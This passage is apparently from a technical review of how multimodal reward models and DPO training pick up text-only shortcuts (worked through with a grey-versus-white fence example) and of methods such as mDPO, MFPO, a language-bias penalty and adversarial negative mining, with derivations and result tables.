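| The rejected response contains a telltale remark | 3 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| The responses differ only in the fence's colour | 0 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| The wording favours the rejected response | −2 | 2.13 | 0.91 |

The pair that differs only in colour counts about four times as much as the pair with the remark.

Li and colleagues also give an interpretation in terms of information. Let ρ be the share of the uncertainty left by the text that the image removes. If each model's loss has fallen to the uncertainty that its inputs leave, then

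SFC ≈ 1 / (2 − ρ).

The weight is 0.5 when the image adds nothing and 1 when it fully determines the label. These values describe averages, so a single pair can fall below 0.5, as the pair with the remark does. The weight is also least informative for a dataset like POVID, where the text alone is nearly enough to determine every label and SFC becomes a ratio of two very small losses.

The coefficient measures whether the text predicts a label, not whether the label is correct. It can therefore reduce the weight of reversed labels that come from a shared language prior. If annotators usually prefer "white fence", the auxiliary model learns to predict that preference, so a label that wrongly favours "white" gets a low weight. A random labelling mistake is harder to predict from the text, so it can keep a high weight.

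With this method, average accuracy across datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent, but accuracy within datasets fell from 91.4 to 90.2 per cent. SFD fell in all six combinations. The 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2 gained 6.4 and 6.8 points across datasets, compared with 10.4 for the 8-billion version.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers that InternVL2-8B wrote to each question. GPT-4o then graded the chosen answers on three benchmarks, and higher scores are better on all three. MMHal-V is a version of MMHal-Bench in which the grader receives the image.

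| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Selecting answers with the standard models gave worse results than no selection in two cases, the RLHF-V model on MM-Vet and the POVID model on LLaVA-Bench. Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons, though some gains on MM-Vet and MMHal-V were very small. Part of the benefit could come from changing the weights in general. Replacing the auxiliary model with a second model that receives the images would test this.

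*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) detects shortcuts without an auxiliary model. During training, it edits responses without changing their meaning and measures how much the score difference within each pair changes. Pairs with large changes get less weight. This should catch a preference for a certain style or phrasing, but it would probably miss a preference for white fences, since an edit that preserves the meaning also preserves the colour.

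### The score as a density ratio

Shortcuts would remain a problem with unlimited training data, because the best possible score can itself depend on them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* for a reward model trained without human preference labels. They keep Qwen3-VL fixed and average its internal vectors at a middle layer over all the tokens of a response. A linear head, which is a list of trainable weights (only 2,048 for the 2-billion-parameter version), turns the average into a score. The chosen responses are captions from the public PixMo dataset, and the rejected responses are mostly altered copies of them.

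Training takes eight pairs at a time and compares each of the eight positives with each of the eight negatives. Let a and b be two responses, each with its image and prompt. P(a) is the probability of drawing a as a positive, and Q(a) is the probability of drawing it as a negative. The comparison then occurs with a as the positive at a rate of P(a)Q(b), and with b as the positive at a rate of P(b)Q(a). If δ is the score of a minus the score of b, the expected loss from the two cases is

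− P(a)Q(b) · log σ(βδ) − P(b)Q(a) · log σ(−βδ),

where β sets the scale of the scores. This is smallest when the predicted preference for a equals the share of cases in which a is the positive, which gives

βδ = log( P(a) / Q(a) ) − log( P(b) / Q(b) ).

One scoring function satisfies this for every a and b at once:

s*(x, v, y) = (1/β) · log( p(y | x, v) / q(y | x, v) ) + C.

Here p is the probability of the response among the positives for that image and prompt, q is its probability among the negatives, and C is a constant. The ratio p/q is called a density ratio. A response scores highly if it is much more probable among the positives than among the negatives, whatever the reason.

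An example with invented figures shows the consequence. Suppose the colour of the fence is correct in 95 per cent of the positives and 50 per cent of the negatives. A remark about the mood occurs in 2 per cent of the positives and 40 per cent of the negatives, independently of the colour. With β = 1 and C = 0, the best possible scores are:

| Description | Colour term | Remark term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
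| Correct colour, no remark | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.13 |
| False colour, no remark | −2.30 | 0.49 | −1.81 |
| Correct colour, with remark | 0.64 | −3.00 | −2.35 |

The false description ranks above the accurate one that includes the remark. More data of the same kind would only make the model's scores match these rankings more closely.

The result depends on several assumptions, some of which don't hold in the actual training. It assumes that the model can learn any scoring function, but a linear head can represent only some. It also assumes that every possible positive is a possible negative and vice versa, but about 8 to 15 per cent of the negatives are captions of other images. These never occur as positives for the image in question, so their ideal score would be minus infinity. The formula also covers only comparisons between a positive and the altered copy of a different caption. In one comparison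 out of eight, a caption is compared with its own altered copy, which shifts the optimum. In a small example, Li and colleagues calculate that this changes the best score difference from log 16 to log 11.

These limits matter even more for ordinary preference data. In VLFeedback, the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt depend on each other through the judge's decision, so the formula does not give the exact score the reward model is trained to produce.

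For the linear head, there is a second result. If training also penalizes large weights with strength λ, the best weights w* satisfy

w* = (β/λ) · E[ σ(−β w* · d) d ],

where d is the difference between the averaged internal vectors of the two responses. The weights are thus an average of these differences, in which comparisons that the head still gets wrong count most. Any consistent difference can enter that average, including length or authorship. Li and colleagues caution that the optimizer they used in practice does not solve exactly this problem.

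### Human captions against model captions

To test the effect of authorship, Li and colleagues trained a head on PixMo's human-written captions as positives and a model's captions of the same images as negatives. The head scored 0.36 on Multimodal RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, where guessing would give 0.50 and reversing all the head's decisions would give 0.64. One might have expected the training to teach accuracy, since models hallucinate.

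The head also chose worse captions than random selection did. Li and colleagues had it pick one of 16 model-written captions for each image in four tests. Between 41.4 and 43.2 per cent of its choices contained an invented object, compared with 37.0 to 40.6 per cent of random choices. The head's rate was higher in all four tests, by 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the head having learned to tell human-written text from model-written text. When models wrote both responses, that distinction no longer helped and happened to favour the worse one. Their explanation is supported by a control in which a second head was trained with the model's captions as positives and altered copies of them as negatives, so that both had the same author. This head scored 0.689 on the benchmark but still did no better than random at picking captions.

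### Changing one fact at a time

The remaining approach is to make the two responses differ in only one fact. In their simplest version, Li and colleagues change one colour, number, size or position word in a caption, so that a red fence becomes a blue one. A program makes these edits without a language model. Both captions have the same author, the same length and nearly the same wording.

Captions of other images would be even easier to collect as negatives. If they are drawn at random from the whole dataset, the density ratio becomes the pointwise mutual information between image and caption, which measures how strongly the two go together. "Grey fence" and "white fence" both go well with a photograph of a fence, so they get the same score in Li and colleagues' simplified model, where errors are equally common for every topic. If the negatives are edited copies instead, the correct version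 scores higher by log(η / (1 − η)), where η is the share of original captions that are correct. This is the same formula as for partly reversed labels. In practice, a model trained only on captions of other images reached 99 per cent accuracy in training but 55.9 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3 per cent.

Li and colleagues used the 2-billion-parameter model to compare 15,000 pairs of single-fact edits with 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V. All figures are accuracies in per cent. The "five categories" exclude safety and simple visual questions, and the last column excludes test pairs that also appear in RLAIF-V.

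| Training pairs | Trained part | Multimodal RewardBench | Five categories | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-fact edits | Linear head only | 67.3 | 57.4 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| RLAIF-V | Linear head only | 57.7 | 54.4 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | All but the vision encoder | 68.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 |

When only the head was trained, the edits did better than RLAIF-V in every column. They also led on VL-RewardBench's pairs about hallucination, 78.1 to 73.7 per cent, although RLAIF-V is meant to reduce hallucination. The two datasets had the same number of pairs, but the edited captions averaged 204 tokens and RLAIF-V's responses 86, so the edits supplied more than twice as much text. Training the whole language model on RLAIF-V closed most of the gap and put RLAIF-V ahead in the five categories. The advantage of the edits is therefore clearest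 when developers train very little of the model. Each result comes from a single training run.

Keeping length equal within a pair also does not train a model to ignore length. Any effect of length on the two scores cancels in their difference, so the loss never penalizes a preference for short or long responses. Other comparisons in training then determine which length the model favors. Li and colleagues saw this in the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench, where length largely determines the result. Heads trained with a mixture of edits scored 99.8 per cent in that category with the 2-billion-parameter model and 18.7 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's head tended to score short responses higher, while the larger model's head tended to score long ones higher.

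A single-word edit can leave a subtler shortcut, because a false caption may also be less likely as English. "Blue fence" is rarer than "white fence", for example, so a head might detect some edits from the wording alone. Li and colleagues tested a related possibility, that their heads simply favour original wording, by making edits that kept a caption true. The 2-billion-parameter head scored the original higher 51.2 per cent of the time, close to chance, compared with 91 per cent for a judge based only on the model's probability for each response. The head's result is encouraging, but true edits may not make a caption sound less likely in the way that false ones do. Training the same head without images would show how many of the false edits it can detect from the text alone.

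The heads also had trouble with ordinary mistakes. They ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93 per cent of the time, but they could not reliably pick the most accurate of 16 different captions. Two heads with similar benchmark scores can also have learned very different things. Li and colleagues trained one head on edits that clearly lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well a caption matches an image, and another on edits that barely changed it. Their accuracies across the five categories were 59.7 and 60.3 per cent, but they differed by 6.4 points on pairs about hallucination.

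### Available shortcuts and used shortcuts

If a text-only model reaches high accuracy, the dataset contains a shortcut. A model with access to the images is a different model and may not use that shortcut, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) explains for language tasks. Testing a trained model without the images does not settle the question either. Its accuracy may fall because the model has never had to work without an image, or stay high because the text and the image lead to the same answer. The InternVL2 models that lost only 2.8 points without images may therefore have used the images when they had them.

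Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that a model could often override a shortcut. Their models had to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70 per cent of the time, and a model that saw both was right 91 per cent. They then rewrote only the first sentence in 300 examples so that the correct answer changed. The model that saw both sentences gave the new answer in 76 to 90 per cent of cases for five of the six kinds of change, and in 42 per cent for the sixth. On a related task with another 300 examples, the figure was about 75 per cent.

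The same test would work for reward models. Researchers could keep both descriptions of the horses and replace the photograph with one in which the fence is white. A model that uses the fence's colour should reverse its preference, while one that penalizes remarks about the mood would not. SFD is less direct because changing the dataset changes the images, prompts and response style all at once. The InternVL2 models' high SFD values still make it likely that they relied on text-only shortcuts to some extent, but other reward models trained on the same data might not.

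Low text-only accuracy does not guarantee a clean dataset either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes shortcuts that appear only when a model has the full input. In one set of sentence pairs, "a boy is crying" tended to be false when the other sentence mentioned a camera, so a model could guess the answer from the two sentences together but not from "a boy is crying" alone. A reward model could similarly learn to prefer "grey fence" whenever the photograph contains horses. A text-only model would miss that rule because it depends on the image, even though it ignores the fence's actual colour.

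## How direct preference optimization can leave the image unused

DPO trains the policy on the same kind of preference pairs used to train a reward model, so the policy can learn the same text-only shortcuts. The DPO loss can fall even if the image played no part in making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

### Two ways to lower the same loss

Suppose the chosen response is "Two brown horses stand beside a grey fence" and the rejected one has "white" in place of "grey". In the earlier invented figures, the odds of "grey" against "white" were 0.10 from the text alone, and the photograph multiplied them by 16.7, to 1.67. If training makes these odds 1,000 times larger and β is 0.1, the DPO loss for the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.406. Training can produce this increase by raising the odds from the text alone or by strengthening the photograph's effect on them. The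 table shows the odds of "grey" against "white" in each case, assuming that a photograph of a white fence shifts the odds by the same factor in the other direction.

| | Text alone | Photograph of a grey fence | Photograph of a white fence | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.006 | 0.693 |
| Only the text expectation changes | 100 | 1,670 | 6.0 | 0.406 |
| Only the response to the image changes | 0.10 | 1,670 | 0.000006 | 0.406 |

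The loss is the same in the last two rows because both responses in the pair share an image. But in the second row, the model is now six times as likely to call a white fence grey as to call it white.

Other pairs can prevent this. A pair with a photograph of a white fence and "white" in the chosen response would shift the text expectation back towards "white". If the dataset contained equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, changing the text expectation alone could not bring the average loss below 0.693, but it could bring the loss down to 0.325 if 90 per cent of the pairs had "grey" in the chosen response.

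Datasets of corrected answers are unlikely to be balanced in this way. If a model tends to call fences white, it will usually be right about a white fence, and the annotator will have nothing to correct. Most corrections to a fence's colour will therefore replace "white" with another colour, and a model can fit them by becoming less likely to write "white", whatever the photograph shows.

### Training without images and testing with noise

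*mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much DPO learns from the images. The researchers trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, once with the images and once without them. The two versions had similar overall scores on MMHal-Bench. Wang and colleagues call this the unconditional preference problem, meaning that the model learns which response to prefer without taking the image into account.

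This result is about what preference training added. Both versions had learned to use images in earlier training, so the result does not mean that either ignored the images in the test. Similar overall scores can also hide different errors, since MMHal-Bench combines eight types of question and gives higher scores to more informative answers.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, instead added heavy noise to images at test time. They asked a preference-trained version of LLaVA-1.5 questions about 100 images, with and without the noise. The noise lowered its accuracy by only 9 per cent. They conclude that the model had memorized text preferences rather than learning to connect text and image.

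The test does not show that preference training made LLaVA-1.5 insensitive to noise. Asadi and colleagues found that models often answer correctly without any image, and LLaVA-1.5 may have been just as insensitive before preference training. Running the same test before and after that training would show whether it caused the insensitivity.

### Tracking what the text alone makes likely

Chen and Li followed the change during training itself. At regular points, they measured how much more probable a response had become with the image and without it:

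R = log( π_θ(y | x, v) / π_ref(y | x, v) )

B = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Chen and Li call R the multimodal gain and B the text-only gain, or language bias. They first tracked both while LLaVA-1.5-7B went through instruction tuning, the second stage of its supervised training, using the model from just before that stage as the reference. The two curves were nearly identical, so they conclude that the text drove the improvement.

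They then tracked DPO on the RLHF-V pairs. For the chosen responses, the text-only gain was larger than the multimodal gain. Their loss included a margin term for the chosen response, −log σ(βR), which penalizes a drop in that response's probability. The next section explains this side effect of DPO.

The curves looked similar for LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLFeedback. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on RLHF-V, the multimodal gain for chosen responses exceeded the text-only gain by more, which Chen and Li take as a sign that the newer model relies less on text. They also froze LLaVA-NeXT-3B's vision encoder during instruction tuning. This lowered several benchmark scores but hardly changed the growth of the text-only gain, so they attribute the bias mainly to the training objective.

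### What the curves prove about the image

Subtracting one gain from the other shows what the curves measure:

R − B = log( π_θ(y | x, v) / π_θ(y | x) ) − log( π_ref(y | x, v) / π_ref(y | x) )

Each term on the right is how much the image adds to the log-probability of the response. Identical curves therefore mean that the image adds as much as it did before training, which need not be zero.

One would also expect near-identical curves during instruction tuning if the model is learning to write in full sentences. Before this stage, LLaVA-1.5 writes strings of short, descriptive phrases. Most of what it then learns about format and phrasing makes a response more probable with or without the image. If this adds 40 to both gains and better use of the image adds another 1 to R, the curves will look almost the same, even though that 1 may determine whether the model describes a fence as grey or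 white.

The DPO result is more worrying, because a text-only gain above the multimodal gain means that the image now adds less to the chosen response. But this can happen even when the image has a stronger influence on the choice between two colours. Suppose training changes the probabilities for the fence as follows:

| | "grey" with image | "white" with image | "grey" from text alone | "white" from text alone |
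|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| After | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

For "grey", the multimodal gain is 0.59 and the text-only gain is 0.92, partly because a probability of 0.50 cannot even double. Yet the photograph now multiplies the odds of "grey" against "white" by 66 instead of 16.7. To find out whether the image matters more or less to the preference, one has to compare the gains of both responses:

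(R_chosen − R_rejected) − (B_chosen − B_rejected)

If this is positive, the image influences the preference more than before, and if it is negative, less. Chen and Li plot all four gains but draw their conclusion from the chosen responses. Their result is good evidence that DPO changes text expectations a lot, but weaker evidence that the trained model uses the image less.

In Chen and Li's human evaluation, three annotators checked descriptions of 100 COCO photographs. They found 155 errors in the descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and 137 after DPO, with almost no change in average length. DPO greatly reduced the number of invented objects but increased nearly every other type of error (attributes, states, numbers, actions and relations). Chen and Li see this as a sign that the model had copied wording from the preference data.

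The counting rules may explain part of the increase. If a description invented an object, annotators did not count further errors about it, such as its colour. A model that describes a real fence instead of an invented dog therefore has more chances to make errors that count.

### Comparing two images for one response

One way to make the image matter is to keep the response fixed and change the image. Both *mDPO* and Jiang and colleagues' method, MFPO, add such a comparison to DPO. With v′ for the altered image, the extra loss is

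L_image = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_chosen | x, v) / π_ref(y_chosen | x, v) ) − β log( π_θ(y_chosen | x, v′) / π_ref(y_chosen | x, v′) ) ).

If training makes "grey fence" more probable by the same factor with the original photograph and the altered one, the two terms cancel and this loss stays the same. To lower it, the model has to make the sentence more probable with the original than with the altered photograph, relative to the reference model.

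Wang and colleagues make the altered image by cropping the original at random. Jiang and colleagues try to damage only the important parts. A program picks keywords from the chosen response, a segmentation model finds the matching regions, and the program adds noise to them. In manual checks of 100 examples each, 86 per cent of the keywords referred to important objects, and the segmentation model found the right region more than 90 per cent of the time. When the model finds no region, the noise covers the whole image.

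Both methods also use the margin term. Jiang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLHF-V with different combinations. The hallucination rate and both CHAIR columns are percentages.

| Losses besides the margin term | Altered image | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench CHAIRs | Object HalBench CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | – | 2.46 | 53 | 21.9 | 10.9 |
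| Image loss only | Noise on key regions | 2.34 | 56 | 24.4 | 13.1 |
| Both | Noise on the whole image | 2.56 | 56 | 21.7 | 10.3 |
| Both | Noise on a random 20 per cent | 2.45 | 52 | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Both | Noise on key regions | 2.69 | 49 | 13.4 | 6.6 |

Adding noise to the whole image hardly reduced the number of descriptions that mentioned an invented object. A model can then satisfy the image loss by recognizing that a picture is noisy and making every description of it less probable, without reading the colour of anything in it. Jiang and colleagues similarly suspect that the model learns to tell such images apart after a few training steps and then goes back to learning text preferences.

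An alteration can also be too weak. If a random crop removes some of the sky but leaves the fence, the altered image still supports "grey fence", and the loss trains the model to give a true description a lower probability. Hiding the fence with noise only partly avoids this problem, because "two brown horses" is still true and the loss lowers the probability of the whole sentence. The loss also doesn't include the word "white", so only the DPO part of the training penalizes that word.

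Jiang and colleagues compared mDPO and MFPO on the same RLHF-V pairs. The CHAIRs rate was 29.3 per cent with mDPO and 13.4 per cent with MFPO. The choice of altered image cannot account for the whole gap, because their own training without any altered image reached 21.9 per cent, already lower than mDPO's rate. Another difference is that MFPO trains on easy pairs before hard ones. Its rate rose to 16.0 per cent when it trained on all pairs at once.

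The evidence on attributes is limited. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the score on MMHal-Bench's attribute questions fell after both DPO and mDPO. MFPO raised LLaVA-1.5's attribute score from 3.08 to 3.33 but left its counting score at 2.25. These averages are consistent with 12 questions per type, which would make the attribute gain three rating points in total.

### Penalizing the text-only gain

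Chen and Li instead propose penalizing the growth of text-only probability directly. Their method for instruction tuning, Language Bias Regularization, adds |B| to the loss with a small weight. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their surroundings, from 50.1 to 54.0. On Object HalBench, it lowered the CHAIRs rate only from 54.7 to 52.2 per cent, but the human annotators found 121 errors instead of 155.

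For DPO, they use a stronger version called the Language Bias Penalty. The published formula contains a sign error:

L_LBP = −log σ(B) = −log σ( β log( π_ref(y | x) / π_θ(y | x) ) )

Chen and Li define B with π_θ on top and π_ref below, so the two expressions have opposite effects. Minimizing the first would reward the model for making the response more probable without the image. Their explanation says that the penalty pushes B towards negative values, which agrees with the second expression. The formula should therefore read

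L_LBP = −log σ(−βB).

With β = 0.1, this penalty rises from 0.69 when B is 0 to 1.31 when B is 10. With the opposite sign, it would fall to 0.31 when B is 10, and training would strengthen the bias it is supposed to remove.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLHF-V were as follows. All figures except the MMHal-Bench score are percentages.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench CHAIRs | Object HalBench CHAIRi |
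|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.11 | 66 | 21.6 | 52.7 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| DPO with margin term | 2.42 | 54 | 25.9 | 53.6 | 15.8 | 8.0 |
| DPO with margin term and penalty | 2.91 | 43 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 12.3 | 6.3 |

Compared with DPO and the margin term, the penalty improved every measure except Cover, and the annotators found only 83 errors. Most of the benefit came in long descriptions. On AMBER, 2.5 per cent of 16-token responses contained an invented object with the penalty and 2.8 per cent without it. At 128 tokens, the shares were 19.4 per cent with the penalty and 24.6 per cent without it.

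Plain DPO still did best on Object HalBench. Chen and Li attribute this to the CHAIR metric, which a model can improve by mentioning the same few objects repeatedly. That could explain a low CHAIRi, but repeating a true object does not lower CHAIRs, which is the share of descriptions that contain a hallucinated object. The 1.3-point difference in CHAIRs is small enough that it could be due to chance.

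Results vary by more than that between laboratories. Using DPO with the margin term on the same model and data, Chen and Li got a CHAIRs rate of 15.8 per cent, while Jiang and colleagues got 21.9 per cent. Chen and Li updated the whole model, while Jiang and colleagues trained a small set of added weights at a much higher learning rate. A comparison of the penalty with MFPO's published scores is therefore weak evidence of which idea is better.

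The gains were also smaller elsewhere. On 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, the penalty lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER from 31.2 to 30.5 per cent. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the penalty did slightly better than DPO, but both versions hallucinated more often on MMHal-Bench than the model did before this training. On AMBER, the penalty version's hallucination rate fell from 52.8 to 28.3 per cent, but its coverage also fell, from 69.5 to 58.0 per cent, so part of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects.

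A model can also lower the penalty without making better use of the image, because it can easily tell whether a prompt includes one. It could make every detailed description improbable when the image is missing and leave its behaviour with images unchanged. B would fall, but the model would be just as likely to call a grey fence white. The penalty can also discourage useful expectations learned from text, such as the best guess about a fence's colour at dusk.

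### Finding negatives with adversarial images

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, change the rejected responses instead. Their method, MBPO, starts with a measure of how much an image contributes to a response:

IIG = log π(y | x, v) − log π(y | x, v_blank)

IIG stands for Image Information Gain, and v_blank is a completely black image. The chosen responses are 10,000 existing answers with a high IIG. For each one, the image's pixels are changed in 20 small steps, each designed to make the chosen response less probable. The model then answers the same prompt with this adversarial image, and its answer becomes the rejected response. Training uses the original image for both responses.

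If the chosen response contains "grey fence", the attack should obscure the colour so that the model produces "white", a negative that the language prior makes likely. But the attack only has to make "grey" improbable, so the model might produce "blue" instead, or still describe the fence correctly in other words. Liu and colleagues do not describe checking that the sampled answer is false.

The MBPO paper trained two Qwen models with a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. Chosen responses received a reward of 2 and rejected ones 0. The training data also includes about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The model writes new answers to these questions during training, and software checks them. The table gives CHAIRs rates on Object HalBench as percentages.

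| Training data | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 14.1 |
| Negatives from images with random noise | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| Negatives from adversarial images | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Checked questions only | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial negatives and checked questions | 7.5 | 6.4 |

Adversarial images produced better negatives than random noise. In one example with random noise, Qwen2-VL-7B answered a question about landmarks with "There is a castle in the image", which may well be true. With the adversarial image, it named the Colosseum and the Pantheon.

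The IIG of the chosen responses also rose during training, while that of the rejected ones stayed low. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses more visual information. But both responses in a pair share the same image, so the model could still learn to tell them apart from the text alone. The chosen responses come from an existing dataset and the rejected ones from the model being trained, so their style may differ. Style cannot by itself explain the advantage over random noise, because the responses in the random-noise pairs come from the same two sources. The checked questions reduced invented objects nearly as much as the adversarial negatives did, without any altered images. On MMHal-Bench, the adversarial negatives alone left Qwen2-VL-7B's score at 3.50 and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 3.68 to 3.56.

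## How rejected responses can push a model toward other errors

When training makes a rejected response less likely, the probability it loses goes to other responses. If the rejected description calls a grey fence blue, developers want "grey" to become more likely, but "white" may become more likely instead. The literature has no settled name for such side effects, so here "negative-example amplification" means any effect of a rejected response on training that is larger than developers intended or in the wrong direction.

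### The gradient of the DPO loss

With d again standing for the difference between the two implicit rewards, the DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(d). Its slope with respect to d is −σ(−d). The reference model stays fixed during training, so its probabilities have no gradient and only the policy's remain:

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−d) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_chosen | x, v) − ∇log π_θ(y_rejected | x, v) ).

Each DPO update moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both terms have the same weight, βσ(−d), where d is the implicit reward margin between the two responses. DPO therefore cannot weaken the penalty on the rejected response without also weakening the support for the chosen one. At β = 0.1, the weight is 0.05 before the first update and 0.018 once d reaches 1.5.

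The weight depends on how far a pair has moved since training began, not on how likely the rejected response was at the start. A pair that rejects "blue fence" therefore starts at full weight even if the model would almost never have written those words.

In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) argue that such responses cause extremely large gradients. They write ∇log π as ∇π / π and point out that dividing by π gives a huge number when π is close to zero. The factor 1/π is 10 for a word with probability 0.1 and 1,000 for one with probability 0.001.

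But a language model does not adjust probabilities directly. It computes a number called a logit for every word, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A small change in a word's logit changes its probability at a rate of π(1 − π), which cancels the 1/π:

∂ log π_i / ∂z_i = 1 − π_i, and ∂ log π_i / ∂z_j = −π_j for every other word j.

The derivative of a word's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 0.90 for a word with probability 0.1 and 0.999 for one with probability 0.001, and it never exceeds 1. A tiny probability therefore doesn't make the gradient for the parameters extremely large, although that gradient can still be large because it adds up over many words and depends on how the parameters affect the logits. The problem with very unlikely words is that the penalty stays strong even when there is almost no probability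 left to remove. A word with probability 0.70 has a derivative of only 0.30, so at equal weight the penalty pushes its logit down less than a third as hard as it does for the word with probability 0.001.

### Three updates at one word

Suppose the fence is grey, and after "Two brown horses stand beside a" the model gives "white" a probability of 0.70, "grey" 0.20 and "blue" 0.10. The table shows how one step of size 1 in the logits would change these probabilities. Real updates are far smaller and change the logits only through shared parameters.

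| Update | Change in logits (white, grey, blue) | White | Grey | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalize "blue" alone | +0.70, +0.20, −0.90 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Choose "grey", reject "blue" | 0, +1, −1 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Choose "white", reject "blue" | +1, 0, −1 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Penalizing "blue" alone raises the other logits in proportion to each word's probability, so the logit for "white" rises more than three times as much as the logit for "grey". The exponential of the "grey" logit grows by a factor of 1.22, but the sum of all three exponentials grows by a factor of 1.69, so the probability of "grey" falls. In this step, a word's probability would rise only if it started above about 0.53.

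When "grey" is the chosen word, both words follow the same text, so the parts of the two gradients that depend on the current probabilities cancel. The logit of "grey" rises, the logit of "blue" falls, and the logit of "white" does not change. "White" then loses probability, although neither response contains it.

In the last row, both colours in the pair are false. The logit of "grey" does not change, but the exponential for "white" grows by a factor of 2.72 and the sum by a factor of 2.14, which cuts the share of "grey" by more than half. Most of this loss comes from rewarding "white", because "blue" started with a share of only 0.10.

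Although every DPO pair has a chosen response, DPO penalizes a wrong word without directly supporting the correct one whenever the two responses are worded differently. Suppose the chosen description is "A pair of horses grazes near a grey fence" and the rejected one is "Two brown horses stand beside a blue fence". DPO penalizes "blue" after "Two brown horses stand beside a", but the chosen response doesn't contain those words, so it provides no direct support for "grey" at that point. It can help only if the model treats the two contexts as similar.

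### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the first kind of update the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They show that in a softmax model, penalizing one output always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other output. Less likely outputs tend to lose probability, and the effect is stronger when the distribution is concentrated on a few outputs.

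The effect is also worse when the penalized output is less likely. Suppose "blue" starts at 0.01 instead of 0.10, with "white" at 0.77 and "grey" at 0.22, which keeps the ratio of "white" to "grey" the same. The same step lowers "blue" to 0.002 and "grey" to 0.14, and raises "white" to 0.86, so "grey" loses eight percentage points while "blue" loses less than one.

This is why it matters whether a negative is easy or hard. An easy negative is a rejected response that the model already gives a low probability, and a hard negative is one that it still gives a substantial probability. In the original example, "white" is the hard negative. Penalizing it alone would lower its probability from 0.70 to 0.59, while raising "grey" from 0.20 to 0.28 and "blue" from 0.10 to 0.13.

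Squeezing makes the model's most likely word even more likely, whether or not it is correct. If the image has made "grey", the true colour, the most likely word, a penalty on "blue" makes "grey" even more likely. The danger is greatest when the language prior outweighs the image and the most likely word is false.

Ren and Sutherland tested the effect on text-only models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probability of the model's top word at each position of the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, so the model was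 assigning much more probability to its top words, which were not necessarily good ones.

Their remedy was to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began to penalise them. The resulting model was slightly worse at first. After four epochs of DPO, however, its answers beat the ordinary model's in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude. For image descriptions, this would mean training a model to write false colours before training it not to, and their experiments do not show whether that is safe.

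### When the chosen response loses probability

DPO trains a model only to widen the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. The gap also widens when both responses become less likely, if the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the lost probability shifts to equally good responses and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

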